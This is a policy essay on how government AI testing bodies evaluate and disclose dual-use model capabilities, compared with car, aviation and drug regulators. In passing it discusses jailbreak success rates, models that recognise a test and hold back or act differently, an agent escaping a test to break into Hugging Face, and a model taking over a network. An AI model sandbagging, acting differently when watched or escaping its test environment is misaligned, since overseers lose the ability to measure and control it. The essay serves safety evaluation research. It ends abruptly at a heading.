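The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that the developer ran before releasing a model called Beam. Twenty novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. One person accounted for about 85 percent of the Kimi group's combined score. The report acknowledges that the sample was small and the result not statistically significant, but concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift". A comparison between two models can't support that conclusion, however many people take part, because the difference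 between them could be zero even if both helped a great deal.

Standard methods would make such errors easier to catch. NIST released its draft on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. Published studies differ in their volunteers, tasks and comparison groups, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing their uplift estimates directly. If a study reported its uncertainty interval, comparison group and the smallest effect it could have detected, readers could tell whether its result was reassuring or uninformative.

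### Testing with and without safeguards

AISI switched off the safeguards in its cyber range. In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that screen for dangerous biology, so blocked answers cannot explain why the volunteers failed.

A test run without safeguards doesn't measure the product that customers use. AISI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra took over a network for $168 therefore doesn't show that any customer can buy the same attack at that price.

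Safeguards need separate tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but 8.5 percent still got through. Averages like this are hard to interpret because criminals share the methods that work and drop the others. On the other hand, a refusal rate doesn't capture the effect of the stricter limits and closer monitoring that OpenAI applies to accounts it considers risky. The time a skilled team needs to get past all the defences together would better indicate how well potential victims are protected.

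Published assessments should therefore give results both with and without safeguards where possible. The result without safeguards indicates how much damage could follow if they failed, and the result with them indicates how likely they are to fail.

### When the model recognises the test

Practice networks often look artificial. They may have invented company names, no real users and tidy files with no history, and the goal may be one that no ordinary customer would set. A capable model can detect these clues and may then behave differently than it would in real use. It might hold back in an ability test, or be more careful to refuse in a safeguard test than it would be with a customer. It might also attack more freely, on the assumption that nobody will get hurt.

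Testers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, or run more and less realistic versions of the same task and compare the scores. They can also give the model a little extra training on similar tasks. If its score then rises by more than that training could explain, the model probably already had the ability. None of these checks is conclusive. They are needed for low scores and refusals, but not for successes, because a model can't succeed at a task it lacks the ability to do. When GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research division's computers, it had the ability to do so, whatever it believed about the network.

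### How quickly results age

Even careful results go out of date quickly, especially those from studies with people. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial in its field tested a model released 21 months before the trial's publication, compared with 3 months for the median preprint, a paper shared before peer review. Trials are slow because researchers must recruit volunteers, wait for them to finish and analyse the data. AI safety bodies can work much faster without volunteers. According to Constantin, AISI finished four days of tests on an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November 2026. It published the results less than three weeks later.

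Tests become outdated, just as results do. AISI spent five months on the Zero Energy range, and both Astra models solved it on their first attempt. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive. Now that the best models succeed every time, AISI can still use the range to see when weaker or cheaper models catch up, but it can measure progress at the frontier only by the time and cost of each solution.

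*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the volunteers' conversations with the models in the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. A lack of hands-on skill was therefore only part of what held the beginners back. Models' advice has become more accurate since mid-2025, so one reason for the trial's reassuring result is already weaker. A testing body that keeps such conversations can put the same questions to each new model within days, but it would need another trial to find out whether better advice lets beginners finish the work.

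## How AI safety bodies differ from existing agencies

The US government has regulated dangerous products for more than a century, so people who want it to oversee AI often start from an existing agency. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates cars, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps companies and civilian departments defend their computers, while the National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence from communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems.

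| Agency | When it acts | Against what standard | Legal power | Who pays | What it must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Mostly after a car goes on sale | Federal safety standards, with star ratings on top | Sets binding standards, can order recalls | Taxpayers | Crash-safety information for car buyers |
| FDA (drugs) | Before sale and afterwards | Evidence that a drug is safe and effective for its intended use | Can keep a drug off the market | Taxpayers and drug makers | Its reviews of drugs with new active ingredients, once approved |
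| FAA | Before an aircraft enters service and afterwards | Airworthiness rules | Certifies designs and factories, can ground aircraft | Mostly taxes on air travel | Its rules, and its orders to correct unsafe aircraft |
| NTSB | After an accident | None (it looks for the probable cause) | Can demand evidence, cannot regulate | Taxpayers | A report on each accident it investigates |
| CISA | Before and after cyber-attacks | Security guidance and directives | Can give orders to civilian federal agencies, but few to companies | Taxpayers | No general duty to publish the flaws it learns of |
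| NSA | Continuously | Largely classified | Sets security rules for military and classified systems | Taxpayers | No general duty, and most findings are classified |
| CAISSI | Before and after a model's release | None agreed | None over developers | Taxpayers | No duty to publish assessments |

CAISI, the US testing centre, is the only one of the seven with neither an agreed standard nor a legal right to examine what it studies. The EU's AI Office is closer to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, because it tests and regulates but doesn't approve models in advance.

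### Crash tests

According to PolicyRisk, a website that explains US policy, NHTSA sets minimum safety standards for every new car, and carmakers certify that their own cars meet them. The agency also runs crash tests and publishes star ratings, so buyers can see which cars do better than the minimum.

For the frontal test, NHTSA straps two dummies into a car, one the size of an average man and one the size of a small woman, and crashes it into a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour. Instruments measure the forces on each dummy's head, neck, chest and legs, and the agency works out the chance of an injury serious enough to need hospital treatment. A car gets five stars if that chance is below 10 percent and one star if it is above 40 percent. NHTSA publishes the test procedures, the reports and a dataset of the ratings. It tells buyers to compare frontal ratings only between cars within 250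 pounds of each other, because the test imitates a collision between two similar cars.

The agency needs no carmaker's permission for any of this. *Safety Ratings*, a guide from the American motoring association AAA, explains that NHTSA buys its test cars from dealers at random, though it lacks the money and time to test every model on the market. An AI safety body can test a model without the developer's permission only if the model is already public.

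Published ratings also put pressure on manufacturers. *Appendix A*, an NHTSA notice about the rating labels, says the ratings give carmakers an incentive to go beyond the legal minimum. By 2005, scores had risen so much that buyers could see little difference between new cars, according to *Vehicle Safety*, a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Stricter standards and better engineering may explain some of the rise, but it is also what one would expect if carmakers cared about their ratings.

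NHTSA's experience is a good argument for publishing results for named products in terms that buyers understand, and for replacing a test once every product passes it. But while NHTSA can translate a star rating into a risk of injury, nobody can translate a model's score of 67 percent on DualChem, the chemistry question set, into a risk of poisoning, because that risk depends on who asks the questions and what they do with the answers. Also, a poor crash rating doesn't help anyone cause a crash, whereas a report that a model is good at breaking into company networks might interest a criminal. The comparison with cars therefore can't settle whether a government should publish assessments of dual-use capabilities.

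### Accident reports

The NTSB has no power to regulate. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport, establishes the probable cause and recommends changes. GAO's *National Transportation Safety Board* (2020) notes that the board cannot make anyone carry out these recommendations, and that about 1,200 of them are open at any given time. But by 2018 the board had closed 82 percent of the roughly 15,000 it had issued, generally because the recipient had dealt with the problem. The trade magazine ISHN reports that recipients act favourably on more than 80 percent on average. The rest often fail because of cost, politics or technology that doesn't exist yet, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Transportation safety board urges changes but can't require them*.

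The board's influence comes partly from its duty to publish. Under *Title 49—Transportation*, the federal transport code, it must put each accident report online free of charge. If a report takes longer than two years, the board must explain the delay to two congressional committees and update them every 90 days. Other agencies may join an investigation but may not help decide the probable cause, because Congress wanted the board to be free to criticise the regulators. The regulators must also reply to the board's recommendations. The FAA may reject a recommendation, but it has to give its reasons. An FAA database holds the board's recommendations to that agency since 1963, along with the FAA's replies.

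*Title 49—Transportation* also bars anyone from using any part of a board report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. The law firm CSH Law says that in practice courts admit the factual portions at most, and never the board's opinion on the cause. Victims can still sue, but they must prove the cause with other evidence. The board can therefore name a cause without deciding who pays, and companies have less to fear from helping it.

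A similar rule might make AI developers more willing to let a government tester publish, but it would disadvantage the public more than it does in aviation. After a plane crash, a victim's lawyers can hire engineers to examine the wreckage. Someone harmed by an AI system may have no access to the version that caused the harm, so the government's report could be the best evidence available.

An agency with a duty to publish can still withhold some material. The NTSB keeps some cockpit recordings and parts of their transcripts from the public, and a court that admits this material must keep it under seal. An AI safety body could likewise publish its conclusions about a model and withhold the transcripts of its tests. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, already has duties modelled on the NTSB's. Since 2002 it has had the authority to send teams to investigate deadly building failures, and it must report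 publicly on what they find. Those reports, like the NTSB's, can't be used in damages suits.

The NTSB starts work after an accident, when the danger is already plain, whereas AI safety bodies try to find the danger beforehand. The NTSB's evidence also has legal protection. Anyone who knowingly conceals part of a crashed civil aircraft can face up to ten years in prison, while an AI company can decline to hand over an unreleased model. And if the Attorney General finds signs that an accident was a deliberate crime, the NTSB must give priority to the FBI, whereas much of the harm that people fear from dual-use AI would be deliberate. The NTSB is therefore a better guide to investigating incidents without a human attacker, such as the OpenAI agent that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, than to assessing what a criminal could do with a new model.

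### Proof before sale

A drug company needs FDA approval before it can sell a drug. It must first test the drug and send the agency the evidence, as FDA's *Development & Approval Process* explains. The law requires "substantial evidence" that the drug is safe and effective for its intended uses, according to Dorsney's legal overview, *The Drug Approval Process*. The FDA does little testing of its own. Its doctors, statisticians and chemists review the company's data and approve the drug if its benefits outweigh its known risks.

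The burden of proof determines what happens after an unclear result. The hypothetical uplift trial of 100 people could rule out neither a slight hindrance nor a large benefit. An FDA-style rule would keep the model off the market until the developer had better evidence. Under the current voluntary arrangements in the United States, the developer could release the model and truthfully announce that the trial found no significant uplift.

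The FDA must also post its review documents online within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. The law doesn't require this for drugs the agency rejects, although the FDA began releasing rejection letters in 2025. Under a similar rule for AI, the public would learn the reasons for each approval, but might learn little about the models that worried the government most.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval rules for frontier AI that draw on both the FDA and the FAA. Developers would have to meet requirements at successive stages of a model's development, much as drug companies run clinical trials and aircraft makers obtain certificates for their factories. It argues that both agencies have excellent safety records and that developing a frontier model broadly resembles developing a new aircraft. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds similar optimism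 among researchers who want to adapt the methods of nuclear and aviation regulators. Some would require developers to prove that certain risks stay below limits set in advance.

The FAA left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's staff, and two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. A government without AI experts would be tempted to delegate to AI companies in the same way.

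Drug approval is also a poor fit for general-purpose models. The FDA judges a drug for an intended use, such as lowering blood pressure, but a model that drafts letters can also write code and answer questions about toxins. The patient who takes a drug's risks is usually the one who hopes to benefit, whereas a criminal could use a model to harm someone who has never used it. Drug development is also much slower. Friends of Cancer Research, a patient advocacy group, estimates that a drug takes an average of about 8.5 years to go from early laboratory discovery to approval, while developers replace frontier models within months. Requiring comparable proof for models would amount to a long moratorium. Some people would welcome that, but supporters of such a rule should acknowledge that they are proposing a moratorium and defend it on that basis.

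### What is new about AI

AI testers have no agreed standard to test against. Vinh Nguyen (formerly the NSA's chief AI officer), Elham Tabassi (formerly NIST's chief AI advisor) and Kat Duffy write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that "there is no settled science of frontier assessment." They point out that tests become too easy, that published results often omit their uncertainty, and that a one-off certificate is of little value for a system that keeps changing.

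These problems make NHTSA's careful process for updating tests hard to copy. The agency changes its rating programme only if an objective test procedure exists. It then publishes a proposal, considers comments and sometimes does more research before making a final decision. That suits cars, because a crash into a barrier at 35 miles per hour is as severe a test as it was last year. By contrast, both Astra models solved AISI's Zero Energy cyber range as soon as they tried it.

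Developers also learn much of what a model can do only after training it. Aircraft engineers can calculate a plane's range and stall speed before anyone builds it, and test flights mostly confirm the figures. The governments at the Bletchley summit called the abilities of frontier models "hard to predict", in a declaration that Araujo and colleagues quote. Users can extend those abilities after release by connecting new tools, without changing the model. An approval agency would therefore have to decide which possible uses to test, with less help from the developer's specifications than the FAA gets from Boeing's.

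Finally, a single model can be used in fields that different agencies regulate. It might help a doctor choose a drug, a bank assess a loan and an engineer design a braking system, and it might also help a criminal attack all three. Each agency could examine how the model is used in its own field without anyone examining the model itself.

### Could existing agencies do the job?

Those who doubt the need for new bodies point out that existing law already covers many AI harms. *Dual Governance* (2023) lists five federal bodies with a role in AI: NIST, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Federal Trade Commission, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's civil rights staff. It finds that at least one of them deals with AI harms in each of several fields, including finance and employment. These agencies also know their sectors, so if a lender's model unlawfully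 turns down applicants, officials who understand lending law will be more useful than experts on cyber ranges.

New bodies may also duplicate the work of organisations that write technical standards, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the UN's telecommunications agency. Araujo and colleagues warn that this overlap could blur responsibility and add bureaucracy. They see a similar risk among the institutes, since each additional country that runs the same general tests adds less than the one before. They suggest that countries could specialise to reduce this duplication. Japan and the Netherlands, for example, could concentrate on computing hardware, since they play a large part in its supply chain.

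The strongest argument for a dedicated AI safety body is that none of the sector agencies can test a general model before its release. The FDA can review a medical device that contains the model, and NHTSA can investigate a car that relies on it, but by then millions of people may be using the same model for other things. Araujo and colleagues accordingly leave the effects of AI in each sector to that sector's agency and give the risks of the most advanced models to a dedicated body.

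Existing agencies have some legal power over AI models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the bureau apparently acted on another company's tip about a loophole in the models' restrictions. The government had not yet had time to set up its new classified testing process. A tip is weak grounds for cutting off every foreign customer, and a bureau with export powers still needs someone who can test the models.

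The case for a separate body is weakest in cybersecurity, where the government already has specialists. Executive Order 14409 made CISA, the NSA and the Treasury jointly responsible for setting up the classified tests. But CISA and the NSA have little reason to study chemistry, and the Brennan Center reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. It also reports that the White House wanted to cut a further $700 million from CISA's budget. The NSA has kept more of its capacity, but it works largely in secret, so a hospital or a software company is unlikely to read its findings.

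The duplication objection is therefore strongest against separate standard-writing and against many countries repeating the same tests. Some overlap is useful even there. Araujo and colleagues note that a second institution can catch what the first missed, and that safety institutes can help other agencies build their own expertise. But a central tester saves other bodies work only if they get its results. CAISI can brief federal agencies in confidence, but standards organisations and foreign regulators mostly have to rely on what it publishes.

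### Does testing without powers lend false credibility?

Other critics think that a body like CAISSI does too little and may even do harm. They worry that a company can tell customers and legislators that the government has tested its model, even though the government could not have stopped the release whatever the results. Araujo and colleagues report the related concern that a comfortable voluntary arrangement could weaken support for real regulation. According to the Brennan Center's analysis, which partly supports the critics, developers can apparently override the government's objections after the 30-day review, although they would risk legal and financial retaliation.

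Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers, who paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. That arrangement damaged public trust in the ratings. Industry funding isn't always so harmful. Drug makers pay fees to the FDA, but they can't take an application to a more lenient reviewer. An AI company can choose its auditor. It also grants access to its models one release at a time, under a non-disclosure agreement, as the Council on Foreign Relations article points out, so even an unpaid tester has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

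NHTSA has long dealt with companies that exaggerate what a government test shows. Its advertising guidelines forbid carmakers to claim a "double" five-star rating or any rating above five stars. *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issues statement* adds that no five-star car can be called the "safest", because the agency doesn't distinguish between cars beyond that rating. These rules work because anyone can look up a car's rating. They also rest on binding standards that every car must meet, even one NHTSA has never crash-tested. No federal law sets a comparable minimum for AI models. If a company says that CAISI tested its model and CAISI publishes nothing, customers can't tell whether the result was good or bad.

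The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, arguing that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, since AISI publishes its own results, but it is closer to the truth for an American reader looking for a recent assessment from the US government.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more prominence and money. Its budget is still $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The NTSB had about $145 million in 2024, and the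 Senate confirms its five members to fixed terms.

Congress may find that kind of independence hard to reproduce. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) favours a new commission free of political pressure, but doubts that Congress still has the constitutional authority to create one after recent Supreme Court rulings. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) proposes independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control.

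The NTSB's history suggests that a tester can lack regulatory power without having a misleading name. The board can't ground aircraft, but few people think its investigations serve to promote Boeing. It has a legal right to evidence, excludes regulators from deciding its conclusions, and must publish its findings. CAISSI has none of these protections, so the critics' worry applies to it with some force. The worry applies less to AISI, which also depends on companies for access but publishes results that outsiders can criticise. Araujo and colleagues recommended that safety institutes guard against industry influence by being transparent and leaving regulation to other agencies. Since June 2026, CAISSI has left regulation to other agencies but has not been transparent.

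## What an assessment reveals and the routes between secrecy and publication

A government can publish some parts of a capability assessment and withhold the rest. It might announce that a model can break into company networks but withhold its score, or publish the score but keep the test questions private. Each piece of information is more useful to some readers than to others.

| What the tester publishes | What a defender learns | What a voter learns | What a rival developer learns | What an attacker learns |
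|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the ability exists | To prepare for such attacks | That the government takes the risk seriously | That the goal is achievable | That the model is worth trying |
| The score | How urgent the problem is | Whether models are improving | How its own model compares | Which model to choose |
| The kind of task | Which systems to protect first | What the score means in practice | Which skills to train | Which attacks a model could help with |
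| The test items | How closely the test resembles real systems | Little without expert help | How to raise a score without improving the model | Practice material, and in biology perhaps dangerous facts |
| The elicitation method | How much effort an attack would take | Little, though outside experts can check the work | How to get more out of its own model | How to get the model's full performance |
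| The model's full outputs | What an attack looks like from the inside | Little without expert help | Examples to train on | Possibly a working attack |

Most defenders need to know only that a model has an ability, how it scored and on what kind of task. A hospital that learns a cheap model can take over a small, badly protected network knows to install its updates and watch for intruders. A transcript of the test would add little. People who write software to detect intrusions would want the transcript, but there are few of them and a government could vet them. Attackers gain most from the test items, the method and the outputs.

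Which details are most dangerous to publish varies between fields, though. A cyber test item may be an old flaw that everyone has patched, in which case publishing it does no harm. In biology, merely naming the kind of task could point to the laboratory step that a model makes easier.

Readers still need some account of the method to interpret a score. AISI reported in 2026 that models perform better when testers give them more computing power, so a tester might publish the computing budget and keep the prompts private.

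### The Kimi K3 assessment

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment of the model's cyber abilities. The US government had halted its public assessments the month before but evidently still allowed at least one report on a Chinese model.

The two bodies ran two main tests. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and measures how far a model gets towards writing working code to exploit them. The Last Ones is a cyber range with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives some figures that appear in the assessment's charts but not in the assessment's text.

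| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks that ended in full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on the range, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

AISI and CAISI put the gap with the American models at the top of their findings. A result near the end of the document matters more to a small company. Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of ten attempts, and the two bodies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. With one success in ten, the true success rate could be anything from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, but that one success is enough to establish that the ability exists, three months after Claude Mythos Preview first showed it.

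They also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. This might interest a criminal, but anyone could have found it out by asking the model to attempt one.

AISI and CAISI are fairly open about the document's limits. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had put in a path for the attacker to find. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited which tests could be run. The two bodies placed Kimi K3 on a general scale of cyber ability, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. That would raise a 50 percent chance of success to about 91 percent. But they had only ExploitBench results for Kimi K3, and they warn that its position is less certain than that of other models.

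They published much less about how they got these results. They said that each attempt on the range could use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, and that the American models ran without their safeguards. They didn't publish the prompts, the route through the range or any transcripts. They also didn't name the American models, calling them only "the most cyber-capable U.S. models".

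AISI and CAISI don't explain these omissions, though some of the reasons are easy to guess. Publishing a route would spoil the range for later tests, and transcripts could help an attacker. It is harder to explain why the models' names were left out. Naming them might have helped criminals choose one, but AISI had already published cyber evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by name that spring. The American side may have wanted the names left out.

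According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, defenders had four days between the assessment and the planned release of the weights, which Moonshot later published. AISI had given a more general warning earlier in July. It found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes AISI's conclusion that defenders "have a short window to prepare" before today's best cyber abilities become available without the same safeguards.

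### What AISI publishes and what it holds back

AISI has described its own rule several times, always in general terms. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the science ministry, promised that the institute would "appropriately share its findings" with policymakers, companies, other countries and the public. The fullest statement is in AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). Under this approach, the institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests. It aims to publish "a select portion" of its results, and restricts proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

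Later statements take the same position. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, AISI explained that it could not release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, leaves out the details of its work on "dual-use science". According to the agenda, AISI shares the findings privately with the rest of the British government, the US government, national security partners and the developers.

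AISI has become more open about some subjects. The test results it published in May 2024 did not name the models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together two years of results in December 2025, and during 2026 AISI published several cyber evaluations of named models. It has been more reserved about biology. Its two posts on biology in October 2026 covered ways to limit misuse, such as removing dangerous material from a model's training data. This difference makes sense because defenders can act on a cyber warning much faster than on a biological one.

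AISI's rule sets no deadline and doesn't define "sensitive", which gives AISI a great deal of discretion. When AISI says nothing about a model's biological abilities, outsiders can't tell why.

### Restricted annexes and vetted readers

A tester can reduce this uncertainty by publishing a summary with a restricted annex. The summary gives its conclusions, the scores and the main limitations. The annex contains the prompts, attack routes and transcripts, and goes only to the developer and the agencies that need them. The public gets a usable warning, but has to trust that the annex supports the summary.

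An AI safety body could provide a partial check by publishing a hash of its annex. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can work back from the hash to the file, but changing a single letter in the file would produce a different hash. Anthropic used this technique in April 2026 when describing software flaws that nobody had yet repaired. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) withheld the documents containing the details and included only a hash of each. Once Anthropic releases a document, readers can check that it is the one the company had in April. Publishing a hash of the annex would stop officials from quietly rewriting it after an embarrassing incident, although it wouldn't show that the original was correct.

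A government might let a few vetted outside scientists read the annex or repeat the tests, and then say publicly whether they agree with the conclusions. But a tester that picks its own reviewers may avoid its critics, and reviewers who sign strict confidentiality agreements may be unable to explain an objection.

Restricting access also protects less when outsiders can reproduce the restricted material. In October 2026 AISI tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. To the extent that they can, withholding a tool offers weak protection if its developer publishes a detailed paper about it.

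### Delay and the case of GPT-2

A tester or developer can also publish everything after a delay. The best-known early example is OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about the model and released a small version. It held back the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. Larger versions followed in May and August. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

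Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. The delay gave outside researchers time to study how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it, but it depended on nobody else building a similar model. In August 2019 two graduate students from Brown University released their own version of the full model, trained with help from the published description. OpenAI had withheld the weights but disclosed that the ability existed, along with the scores and much of the method, which was enough for a capable imitator.

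The lack of misuse doesn't show whether OpenAI's delay was wise, because the model may have been harmless all along or the warning may have helped. A delay is easier to justify when someone has a specific task to finish before it ends, but nobody had such a task as a result of OpenAI's fears about fake news.

### How the software industry discloses flaws

Software security has a long-established practice for that kind of job, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker in private, the maker writes a patch, and the finder then publishes the details. A deadline keeps the maker from ignoring the report. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* gives 90 days as the typical period. Deadlines also cause friction. In 2015 Google published a flaw in Windows shortly before Microsoft's patch was due, and Microsoft objected publicly.

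AI developers now follow similar rules for flaws their models find in other people's software. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out its approach. Anthropic used a 90-day deadline in 2026 but will shorten it for flaws reported from 1 January 2027, according to *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

| Situation | Anthropic's target from January 2027 |
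|---|---|
| Critical or high-severity flaw | Publish after 30 days, or after a patch if that comes first |
| Other flaws | Publish after 45 days, or after a patch if that comes first |
| Flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days |
| Maker is close to a fix and asks for more time | Up to 14 days extra (7 if attackers are using the flaw) |
| Full technical details | Usually 30 days after the patch |

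The final delay gives users time to install the patch, since a detailed description would help attackers target those who haven't. The shorter deadlines reflect how quickly AI can now find flaws. If one model can find a flaw overnight, an attacker with a similar model may find it well before 90 days are up.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, but it gave the model only to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use the model for defensive work. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they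 would pay. It had no plans for a general release, and promised to report publicly on the lessons within 90 days.

Anthropic also published test scores and described a few flaws that the software's makers had already patched. It withheld the details of the rest because over 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

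The group of users grew during the year. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, if they met its security requirements. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company said that a wider release would need safeguards that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models.

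Anthropic also had to loosen its confidentiality agreements so that partners could share what they learned. The first partners had asked for the agreements, which kept useful findings inside the group. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, financial regulators had been pressing for the change in private.

AI is finding software flaws much faster than people can check and repair them. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. The final share should be higher, because some of the reports were only days old and some may have been false alarms.

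The dashboard also reveals information in stages. Before Anthropic reports a flaw, the public sees only a hash and a date. After the report, the public sees how serious the flaw is, and after the deadline, the name of the software and the type of flaw. About three weeks after the dashboard's launch, the security company VulnCheck complained that Anthropic had still not revealed ten flaws that were past the 90-day deadline. Anthropic's published deadline made that complaint possible, and outsiders cannot make a similar one about AISI because its rule has no deadline.

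### Coordinated disclosure of AI capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar system for reporting dangerous abilities of AI models, based partly on interviews with 66 experts. Whoever discovers such an ability, the "finder", reports it to a coordinator, ideally an office in the US government. The finder could be the developer, an outside tester, an independent researcher or a government body such as AISI. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to "defenders" before the public learns about the ability. Defenders include government agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and firms that make DNA to order.

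They illustrate the system with a hypothetical company that discovers, partway through training, that its new model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA confirms the finding and informs the National Security Council, while the company tightens its security against theft. Over the next year, agencies and the company use the model to find and patch flaws in power grids and other systems. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

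Project Glasswing resembles the middle of this story, except that a company chose the defenders and the public heard about it on the first day. The clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 established is also similar, but it handles software flaws, not reports about what models can do.

The comparison with software works better for weak safeguards than for dangerous abilities. The maker of a faulty program can usually repair it, and the developer of a model can fix a jailbreak in much the same way, a parallel that AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored in September 2025. But the developer of a model that is good at hacking can't repair everyone else's computers. Thousands of defenders may have different jobs to do, and the coordinator has to decide when enough of them have finished.

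The proposal could also fail at each stage. Finders may keep quiet. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies feared leaks of trade secrets and damage to their reputations, and that many employees had signed non-disclosure agreements without legal protection for whistleblowers. A tester who shows that a model can work out nuclear secrets might break the law by doing so. Researchers who don't trust the official channel may post their findings online, where attackers can read them.

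The coordinator would hold reports on the most dangerous abilities of the best models, and foreign spies would badly want those reports. It would also have to judge which reports are serious, with little settled science to go on. O'Brien and colleagues expected it to receive 100 to 1,000 reports a year and to need about 15 staff and $8 million. Vague definitions could lead to many more reports, because companies that fear penalties for not reporting would report everything.

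Defenders might not know that a problem is theirs. CISA is an obvious choice to handle cyber-attacks, but no existing agency clearly deals with models that deceive their users. Even a well-informed defender may be slow to act, as the one-in-eight figure suggests.

Under the proposal, the information might never become public. Defenders would get as much time as possible before publication, but there is no deadline. Agencies can always find a reason to wait a little longer, and without a deadline no one outside them could object.

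O'Brien and colleagues state that secrecy can give defenders more time only if attackers are unaware of the ability or lack access to a model that has it. Kimi K3 met neither condition once Moonshot had published the weights and the assessment was online. For a closed model, AISI's figures give a rough limit on useful secrecy. If open-weight models reach the same cyber abilities four to seven months later, a coordinator that stays silent for a year would leave people outside its circle unprepared for several months while anyone could download a comparable model. A deadline of about three months, close to the old norm for software, would give selected defenders a head start and still warn everyone else before an open-weight equivalent is likely to arrive.

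## What publication gives defenders and the public

People who want governments to publish capability assessments expect readers to use them in different ways. A network administrator might install updates sooner, a company might choose another model, and a legislator might ask a minister why nobody acted. A published assessment can also be unhelpful to each of them for a different reason.

### Time to prepare

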